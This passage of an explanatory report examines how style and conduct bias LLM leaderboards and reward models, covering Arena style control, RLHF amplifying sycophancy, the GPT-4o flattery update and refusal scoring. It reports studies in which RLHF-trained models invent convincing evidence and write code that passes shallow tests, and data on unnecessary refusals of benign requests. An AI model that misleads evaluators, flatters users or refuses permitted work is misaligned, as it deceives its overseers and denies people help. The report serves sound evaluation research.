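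Scale AI controlled for differences in token count, markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and controlling for markdown alone raised it from ninth to fifth.

Users favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate waiting with careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. One possible factor is that some models work through a problem before they answer, which takes time and can improve the result. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult requests. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh.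 That correction may have removed some of the benefit of thinking as well as a bias towards slow answers.

### A wider set of features in French

How far a ranking moves also depends on which features count as style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They first controlled for markdown, code blocks and emoji, then added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

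With the formatting controls alone, the corrected scores had a correlation of 0.985 with the original ones, but Mistral's mistral-large-2512 still dropped from 3rd to 24th and mistral-medium-2508 from 2nd to 15th. Many models have similar scores, so a small correction can move a model many ranks. With controls for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

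In the full analysis, a one-standard-deviation advantage in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold type and 8.3% for length. The formula subtracts the effect of varied vocabulary from the model's score, as it does for bold type, but whether varied vocabulary counts as style is debatable. A writer with more to say may need a wider range of words, and readers have to read the text to notice the variety.

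The style features added little to the formula's accuracy in predicting single votes, which was 63.5% with formatting controls and 64.2% with all the features. A small influence on each vote can still change a ranking, because it pushes a model's results in the same direction across thousands of votes.

### How Arena applies style control today

According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. The original formula is easy to adapt to other votes. *MedArena* (2026), for example, applies it to clinicians' preferences and adds a term for citations.

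However, style coefficients vary by setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In the *RSI Arena* votes, lists (0.29) and bold type (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17), the opposite of LMSYS's result, although the smaller number of votes makes these estimates uncertain.

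Arena has since used the same technique to correct biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. These corrections are less controversial than style control because an answer's position on the screen doesn't depend on how good the model is.

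Arena now also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error. This range covers only chance variation in the votes, not uncertainty about which features to control for. In the French data, the choice of features changed the ranks of almost a third of the models by ten places or more.

### Whether corrected rankings are closer to capability

If style control removes only bias, the corrected ranking should agree more closely with benchmarks that check whether answers are correct. Two recent studies tested this, and neither found closer agreement.

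In the study by Huang and colleagues, style control changed the ratings considerably but hardly changed the correlation with benchmark progress, which went from 0.73 to 0.72. Before the correction, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best of the ten new models by 1,182 points to 1,161. Afterwards the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The spread between the best and worst of the ten models shrank from 365 points to 208.

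After correction, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.72 with the typical length of a model's answers, down from 0.78. The models that write more may actually have been better in this group, or the correction may have been too weak. A sample of ten models is too small to distinguish between these explanations or to detect a modest improvement in agreement with benchmarks.

Zilinskas and colleagues ranked many more models. They compared their corrected rankings with external benchmarks and concluded that the correction did not bring the rankings demonstrably closer to capability. They recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

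The earlier *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction, for answer length, to a test with an AI judge, and the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This made the AI judge's ranking more like the public's but not necessarily more accurate, because Chatbot Arena is itself a preference ranking and LMSYS had not yet introduced style control there.

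### The objection that length carries substance

A possible explanation for the weak results is that some longer answers win because they contain something useful, such as a missing step, an example or a warning. Style control adjusts for length without measuring content, so it subtracts the advantage of longer answers even when that advantage comes from useful content.

LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its working on a reasoning problem. Its answer is longer and may also be more likely to be right. The formula leaves out the quality of the answer, which is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause (length) and the outcome (the vote).

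In the earlier example, suppose voters are indifferent to length and choose only on quality, but B's longer answers are usually better because they include the working. The program will still give length a positive coefficient, because longer answers win more often. The 0.5 it subtracts from B's lead would then be entirely due to quality, and lowering B from 60% to 48% would be a mistake. If B's extra 300 tokens were padding instead, the same subtraction would be right, even though the votes and token counts could be identical in both cases.

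Length is also a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome, when the question is how the choice of model affects the vote. The model determines how long the answer is, and the length may then influence the voter. Unlike controlling for a confounder, which removes a distortion, controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect. Controlling for length is therefore right for finding out which model people would prefer if both wrote equally long answers, but wrong for finding out which model they prefer when both write at their usual lengths.

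LMSYS treats length as a confounder but concedes that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls length a mediator and asks what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length. Even then, the quality of the answer can distort the estimated effect of length. It is also unclear what an equally long answer would look like, since a model that had to halve its answers might cut either the pleasantries or the proof.

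Style control can also remove too little. A count of tokens and headers doesn't capture false claims or confident wording that misleads human raters. Zilinskas and colleagues stress that the corrected score still reflects voters' preference, not pure skill. The score may therefore retain some bias while losing some substance.

### What a randomised test would require

More votes would make the length coefficient more precise but would not separate padding from explanation. Adding a measure of quality to the formula would help, but someone would then have to check the answers, which preference rankings don't require.

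Random assignment can separate the effect of style from the effect of quality. Researchers would prepare two versions of each answer that differ only in style and randomly choose which one each voter sees. Quality would be the same in both groups, so only style could explain a difference in votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

Markdown suits this design because a program can remove headings and bold type without changing any words. Length is harder to isolate, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) found with human annotators. In its original pairs, the higher-quality output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and annotators chose it in 66.9% of comparisons. A model then produced new outputs with the lengths reversed, and returning annotators judged the pairs again. The paper concludes that this still couldn't separate a bias towards length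 from real quality, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word count may change more than the length.

A convincing trial of length bias would need at least three versions of each answer: a short one, one padded with repetition and one lengthened with relevant explanation. Someone would have to check that the padded version made no new claims and that the explanation was correct. Votes for the padded version over the short one would show how much of the effect of length on votes is bias, and leaderboard operators could subtract only that part.

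## What happens when models are trained on such ratings?

Training models on ratings that are biased towards conduct changes how the models behave, favouring whatever raises ratings most easily. When the same ratings are used only for evaluation, the bias can rank models in the wrong order but doesn't affect their behaviour.

### How a small bias grows

RLHF usually runs as a loop:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
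2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
3. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. People rate the updated assistant, and developers may use those ratings in the next round.

Unless the people doing the rating check the facts, nothing in this loop does.

Even when conduct has a small weight in a rating, it can account for most of the rating's gain in training. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and conduct 0.1. If training can raise conduct by 40 points but accuracy by only 2, the rating gains 0.1 × 40 = 4 points from conduct and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points from accuracy. Over two thirds of the apparent improvement then comes from conduct.

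Training also magnifies small differences in score. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant moves away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the ideal end point of training is

new probability of answer *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp( β × *R*(*x*, *y*) )

where β is the strength of the training and ∝ means "in proportion to". In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model scored the padded wrong answer 0.18 higher than the short correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a grader with those scores would choose the wrong answer 54% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. But suppose an assistant starts out giving the correct answer 90% of the time and the padded wrong one 10% of the time:

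| Strength of training (β) | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 96% |

These strengths are illustrative, and real training only approximates the formula.

A reward model can have a similar effect without any training. In best-of-*N* selection, the assistant writes *N* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The user gets the wrong answer whenever it appears at least once, which happens in 65% of cases with ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A scoring lead of 0.01 would do as much harm here as one of 0.18.

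Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general rule. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as agreeing with a user's false belief,

change in share = *p* (1 − *p*) × ( *m*₁ − *m*₀ ) / *Z*

Here *p* is the share of answers that show the behaviour before training, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(β*R*) among answers with and without it, and *Z* is the average over all answers. The behaviour becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If the assistant almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, *p* is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Because the exponential gives the highest scores most of the influence, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average.

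Shapira and colleagues found experimentally that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that this changed the assistant's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They argue that optimisation amplifies this bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the reward.

### Style bias in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for these biases in five reward models. Four were recent, including the one that led the public leaderboard RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model for comparison.

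In one test, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When a wrong answer was shown with and without the hedge, all five models favoured the version without it. This bias could plausibly come from human raters' trust in assertive answers, although the tests don't establish its source.

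In another test, a user suggested a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so not knowing the answer could not explain a mistake. The models still favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. The leaderboard's top model did so in 31%, and the older model had the highest rate.

The results for length were less predictable. The older reward model favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

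Fein and colleagues partly corrected some of these faults. They identified a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates hedged answers from direct ones, then removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction reduced the length bias. The method did not work for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses.

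Most of these tests use questions with a known answer, which makes errors clear but leaves out much of what people ask assistants. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test that uses ordinary requests from Arena. It keeps only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will fail this test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies even simpler cues, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

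A biased reward model may not change an assistant's behaviour much, because the effect also depends on how the assistant behaved before training and how strong the training is. Researchers have to train an assistant with the reward model to find out.

### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and had people judge the outputs. They distinguished three rewards: true correctness, human evaluators' verdicts, and the cheaper automatic score that replaces those verdicts in training. They compared each model's correctness and human approval before and after RLHF.

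In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every unit test (34 on average). The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, both small models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for the same kind of question, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated the reward for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts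 was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They approved an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct.

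| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that training had improved correctness. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

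The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The error rate rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase doesn't come from a few gullible people either. The evaluators also didn't make less effort. The readers used their full three minutes each time, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

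The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the question-answering model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing to look at. The original model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model's arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

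In the programming result, the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, yet people approved them more often. The programs tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed most of the full set. Training had made the programs look more correct under a quick check, so pleasant conduct does not explain the higher approval. Drift can therefore follow from any gap between what a grader checks and what is true, including a preference for conduct.

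### Rewarding correctness directly

RLHF might have had these effects regardless of the reward, perhaps because the training algorithm damages models or makes their errors harder to see. Wen and colleagues tested this by training with a reward for true correctness. The question-answering model received the reward only when it chose the right answer, and the programming model only when its code passed all the unit tests.

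On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved increased much less than under the original rewards. The training algorithm could therefore improve correctness when training rewarded it, which suggests that the reward was the main cause of the original result.

In the programming comparison, both rewards came from unit tests. The simulated reward required passing only the two simplest tests, and training on it raised approval but barely improved correctness. Training on the full set of tests improved correctness. An automatic check that covers too little can therefore fail in the same way as a hurried person.

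The question-answering comparison is harder to interpret. The correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward better arguments. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Some of the protection may therefore have come from poor persuasion rather than greater honesty. Developers might be reluctant to use such a reward, because evaluators gave the improved model little credit for its improvement. The reward also requires a known answer or a test, which most open-ended requests lack.

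### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

If correctness is hard to reward, developers can instead penalise the conduct that inflates scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the most obvious version, a penalty on length. They trained a small Llama model with the reward model that had topped RewardBench 2, and changed the reward to

new reward = *R*(*x*, *y*) − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

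They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting.

| Average result | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became more confident and much less accurate. Their stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already treat an answer without hedges as a confident one. With length penalized, training pushed the models toward confidence instead. Shortening the answers may itself have caused some of the loss in accuracy, although scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,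 didn't change.

The runs without a penalty are evidence that RLHF does not always do harm. Training left accuracy and stated confidence unchanged, even though the reward model had the biases that Fein and colleagues measured. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, whose models also kept roughly the same accuracy. They found a difference in human approval, which the newer experiment did not measure.

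Developers could easily miss such a side effect, because they often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, and training produces new answers that may be unlike those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed collection can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that it worked.

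They also examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the request. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in their training runs.

### Training models to be warmer

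So far, training has raised approval without improving accuracy, but a change in conduct might also lower it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested this for warmth. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

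The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and produced a warmer version of each reply, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same intended content. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to imitate these replies. The models answered questions with known answers before and after training. GPT-4o marked the responses, and the researchers checked its marking against human annotations.

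| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4 to 35%. The abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

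Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This makes a general loss of ability unlikely.
- They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so weaker safeguards don't explain the errors.
- Their answers were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
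- Three of the models also went through "cold" training on the same conversations, with direct and neutral replies. Their results ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.

The cold models are the most useful control because they had the same kind of training on the same conversations. They make it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the errors. The preprint had only two cold models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may still have differed in more than warmth. Instructing models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

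The study supports the claim that training for warmth can reduce accuracy. It does not show that graders cause the reduction, because the training used no ratings or reward model. The models learned to imitate replies that the researchers had deliberately made warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may link warmth with agreement because raters reward warmth over correctness, or because people often sacrifice honesty for kindness in the conversations that models learn from.

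Ratings could still start the process, since participants in Naveed and Fain's study rated the most accurate persona lowest. If training on such ratings made a model warmer, the *Nature* results suggest that it might also become less accurate. No experiment here tests the whole chain from ratings to warmth to errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest real-world example of the whole loop comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

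OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change, including the ratings, had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. User ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI has not shown that they were the only cause.

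The account is more definite about the checks before release. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI's user trial could not provide an independent check on the model, because it measured thumbs ratings, which the training had already rewarded, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial. OpenAI later said that releasing the model was a mistake, and that it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

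## When should conduct count in the score?

Whether conduct should count in a score depends on what readers will use the score to decide. Some people read a leaderboard to pick an assistant for themselves, and a grader who rewards clear, courteous answers helps them. The same grader may mislead readers who want to know how capable a model is.

### The case for counting conduct

A correct answer is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Someone with a burst pipe first needs to know how to shut off the water, and one correct sentence explaining that is a better answer than a correct essay that gets to it in the sixth paragraph. Clarity, tone and suitable length are part of what the user receives, and developers have little reason to improve them if they don't count in any score.

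A preference is also direct evidence of what someone wanted, because the voter wrote the request and knows its purpose, while an outsider has to guess. The experts in *Search Arena* often disagreed with the original voter, and an expert who overrules a vote may be replacing the user's aim with their own. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the account of style control that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote for LMSYS, accepts that style matters to people. It presents style control as a way to see the effects of style and content separately.

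### The case for keeping conduct out

A firm that buys an assistant to check invoices loses money if it reads a score for pleasant answers as a score for correct ones. A regulator judging whether a model could help someone break into computer networks can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the model. A model that is curt or often refuses will do badly in a preference ranking, but it may be as capable of hacking as the top-ranked model.

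Users also cannot prefer accuracy that they cannot check. Suppose someone compares two answers about tax, and each looks 80% likely to be right. They will then choose by manner, even if they care about accuracy a hundred times as much as manner. Their vote may differ from the one they would have cast after an accountant had read both answers. Economists call products with this problem credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them.

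Votes are therefore good evidence about qualities that users can see, such as readability, but poor evidence about qualities they can't. People outside the conversation don't vote, although a harmful answer may affect them most.

### Holding the answer fixed

One way to separate many of these cases is to rewrite the answer in a different manner, keeping its claims, degree of certainty and recommended actions the same, and ask whether the score should change, given the decision it supports. This test helps to choose the criterion, whereas Tripathi and colleagues, in defining a leak, take the criterion as given and check whether a grader keeps to it.

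Suppose two versions of a tutoring assistant explain to a 12-year-old why 3/4 is larger than 2/3. One converts both fractions to twelfths step by step, and the other puts the same conversion in a single dense line. Their tutoring scores should differ because the purpose of tutoring is to help the pupil learn, but their mathematics scores should be the same. The best evidence for how much the tutoring scores should differ is how well pupils do on the next problem. Pupils' own ratings are weaker evidence because a pupil may like praise more than a good explanation.

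A medical answer needs one score for usefulness to patients and another for medical knowledge. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and two answers both advise calling an ambulance at once. One opens with that advice, while the other puts it after six paragraphs on possible causes. The second answer should score much lower on usefulness, because the patient may stop reading too early, but the same on medical knowledge. Warmth should never make up for wrong advice.

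Conduct should not affect the score on a mathematics benchmark with a known final answer, because headings and a friendly tone don't change whether the answer is correct. If the benchmark grades proofs, a proof should lose marks for a missing step, but leaving out the step changes the argument as well as its presentation.

### Format instructions and hedging

Compliance is harder to classify because following a format instruction is a capability, and an important one when a program has to read the output. The *RSI Arena* model that did badly on GPQA did so mainly because it left out the required last line. Adding that line without changing the model's chosen answers should raise a score for following instructions but not a score for scientific knowledge. A benchmark can separate the two by reporting how often the model used the required format and how often it chose the right answer, regardless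 of format.

Hedging can look like timid manner when it is part of the claim. "This rash is harmless" and "this rash is probably harmless" say different things, so swapping them does not hold the answer fixed. A scoring rule can reward the right amount of doubt. One common rule takes the probability that the assistant states and charges it the squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

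penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

An assistant that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it always states 50%, and 0.30 if it always claims certainty. Overstating and understating confidence therefore both increase the penalty. A hedge that appears on every answer, such as a reminder that the assistant is only an AI, doesn't help the reader decide which answers to trust, so it should not raise the accuracy score.

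### Right and wrong refusals

Graders cannot use the fixed-answer test to decide how to score a refusal, because replacing a refusal with an answer changes everything the user receives. They first have to decide whether the system should have complied with the request, as *RM-Bench* does for its questions about bombs and video games.

AI judges can get that decision wrong by reacting to single words. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal. AI judges could label it toxic because it contains the word "illegal", although a trader might ask it in order to obey the law.

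*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the opposite error. A prompt in Telugu asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics. The AI judge rated the response acceptable because it discussed ethics. The instructions would have been just as harmful without that section, so it should hardly have affected the safety score.

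### How users and AI judges score refusals

In ordinary use, the people who vote on a refusal are the ones who wanted the answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A classifier that was about 88% accurate on test examples identified ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. A companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), had two AI judges compare the same answers.

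| Grader | Ethical refusals: win | Tie | Loss | Technical refusals: win | Normal answers: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 16% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 27% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 24% | 50% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did, but they lost at nearly the same rate. Much of the difference comes from ties, which users declared far more often. When a tie counts as half a win, which makes the comparison fairer, ethical refusals scored 23 percentage points below normal answers with users, 10 with GPT-4o and 17 with Llama.

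The AI judges were still more lenient, but only towards ethical refusals. For technical refusals, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 16 points with both users and GPT-4o, and 23 with Llama. Pasch suspects that safety training led the judges to favor refusals that cite ethics, but he had no data on how developers trained them, and both models are now old.

These figures don't show whether users or judges were right, because nobody decided which requests deserved a refusal. The closest substitute is an automatic filter from OpenAI that Pasch ran on the prompts behind the ethical refusals, which flagged only 30% of them as unsafe. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, which suggests that many of the refusals were unnecessary, though the filter may also have missed some harmful requests. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts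 and 7% on the rest, so users made only a small allowance for a good reason to refuse.

How a system refuses also affects its score. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because they included an explanation or offered an alternative. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the asker's intent accounted for 0.04%. People reacted worst to flat refusals. Of the alternatives to full compliance, answering part of the request drew the least negative reactions. If people hardly consider intent, their ratings are weak evidence of whether a refusal was justified.

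A refusal can also end the conversation. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. The comparison is valid only if nothing else about the prompts influenced both the refusal and the user's next step. Another message also isn't always a sign of satisfaction. For one model, refusals appeared to make another message more likely, though the effect wasn't statistically significant, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request.

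A company that loses users this way has a commercial reason to count refusals against a model. Those losses belong in a score for user retention, but they aren't evidence of whether answering would have been safe.

### Disagreement between AI judges about safety

A separate safety score helps little if graders disagree about what is safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges answer yes-or-no questions about responses written by GPT-4o mini. One group of 300 requests concerned regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and another group of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

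| Question to the judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |

The judges agreed most on whether a response refused a violent request, which is visible in the text. They agreed no better than chance on the safety of regulated advice, though their verdicts matched 74% of the time. One judge explains much of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe on the ground that an AI system should not give such advice. If five judges rated every response safe and a sixth rated four fifths of them unsafe, verdicts would match in 73% of comparisons, but alpha would fall below zero. The judges applied different rules about who may give advice, and more verdicts would not settle which rule is right.

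Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ran something close to the fixed-answer test. They told GPT-4o mini to rewrite each piece of regulated advice in ten ways, such as more formally or with the verdict last, while keeping the facts and the overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on the different versions matched only 78% of the time. Some of the differences may be justified, because two of the rewrites made the recommendation bolder or more cautious. GPT-4o mini's own verdicts matched 99% of the time, but this isn't evidence of good judgement because it called nearly everything safe.

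### Disagreement between users

If conduct counts because users value it, someone has to decide whose preferences to use. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. On average, these personal rankings correlated with the overall ranking at only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 under the Elo system.

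Those figures probably exaggerate the differences in taste. The users averaged 59 requests each, spread over as many as 20 models, so each user saw each model only about six times. Even people with identical tastes would produce different rankings from so few votes. The choice of formula also matters, since the two correlations differ even though they come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Elo smooths away individual differences, but Bradley–Terry can give a model an extreme score after one or two lucky wins.

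Some of the disagreement between users seems real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their requests. Their error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when they predicted the average user's ratings for everyone. They tested this on only 18 users and had used the same users' results to choose the predictor's design, so the gains may be smaller for new users.

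Comparing large groups reduces the noise. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Age was the main source of disagreement, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that groups of Arena voters could hold opposite preferences between the same two models.

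Conflicting preferences can make any single ranking arbitrary. Suppose three equally large groups rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength, even though every pair has a clear winner.

### Reporting two scores

One compromise is to publish accuracy and conduct separately. Li and colleagues describe a choice between a terse model that is strong on substance and a weaker one that writes long, attractive answers, and say that which is better has no one-dimensional answer. With two scores, the regulator can look at accuracy, the person choosing a chat companion can give more weight to conduct, and neither has to guess what went into a total.

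Scoring conduct and accuracy separately doesn't guarantee independent measurements. If the same grader gives both scores without checking the facts, their impression of the conduct can influence the accuracy score through a halo effect. A separate conduct score may also carry little information. When Petrova and colleagues asked people to compare models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. An ordinary conversation may have given people little basis for judging those qualities.

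Anyone who must choose one model still has to combine the scores, unless one model leads on both. Publishing the weight at which the order changes would help:

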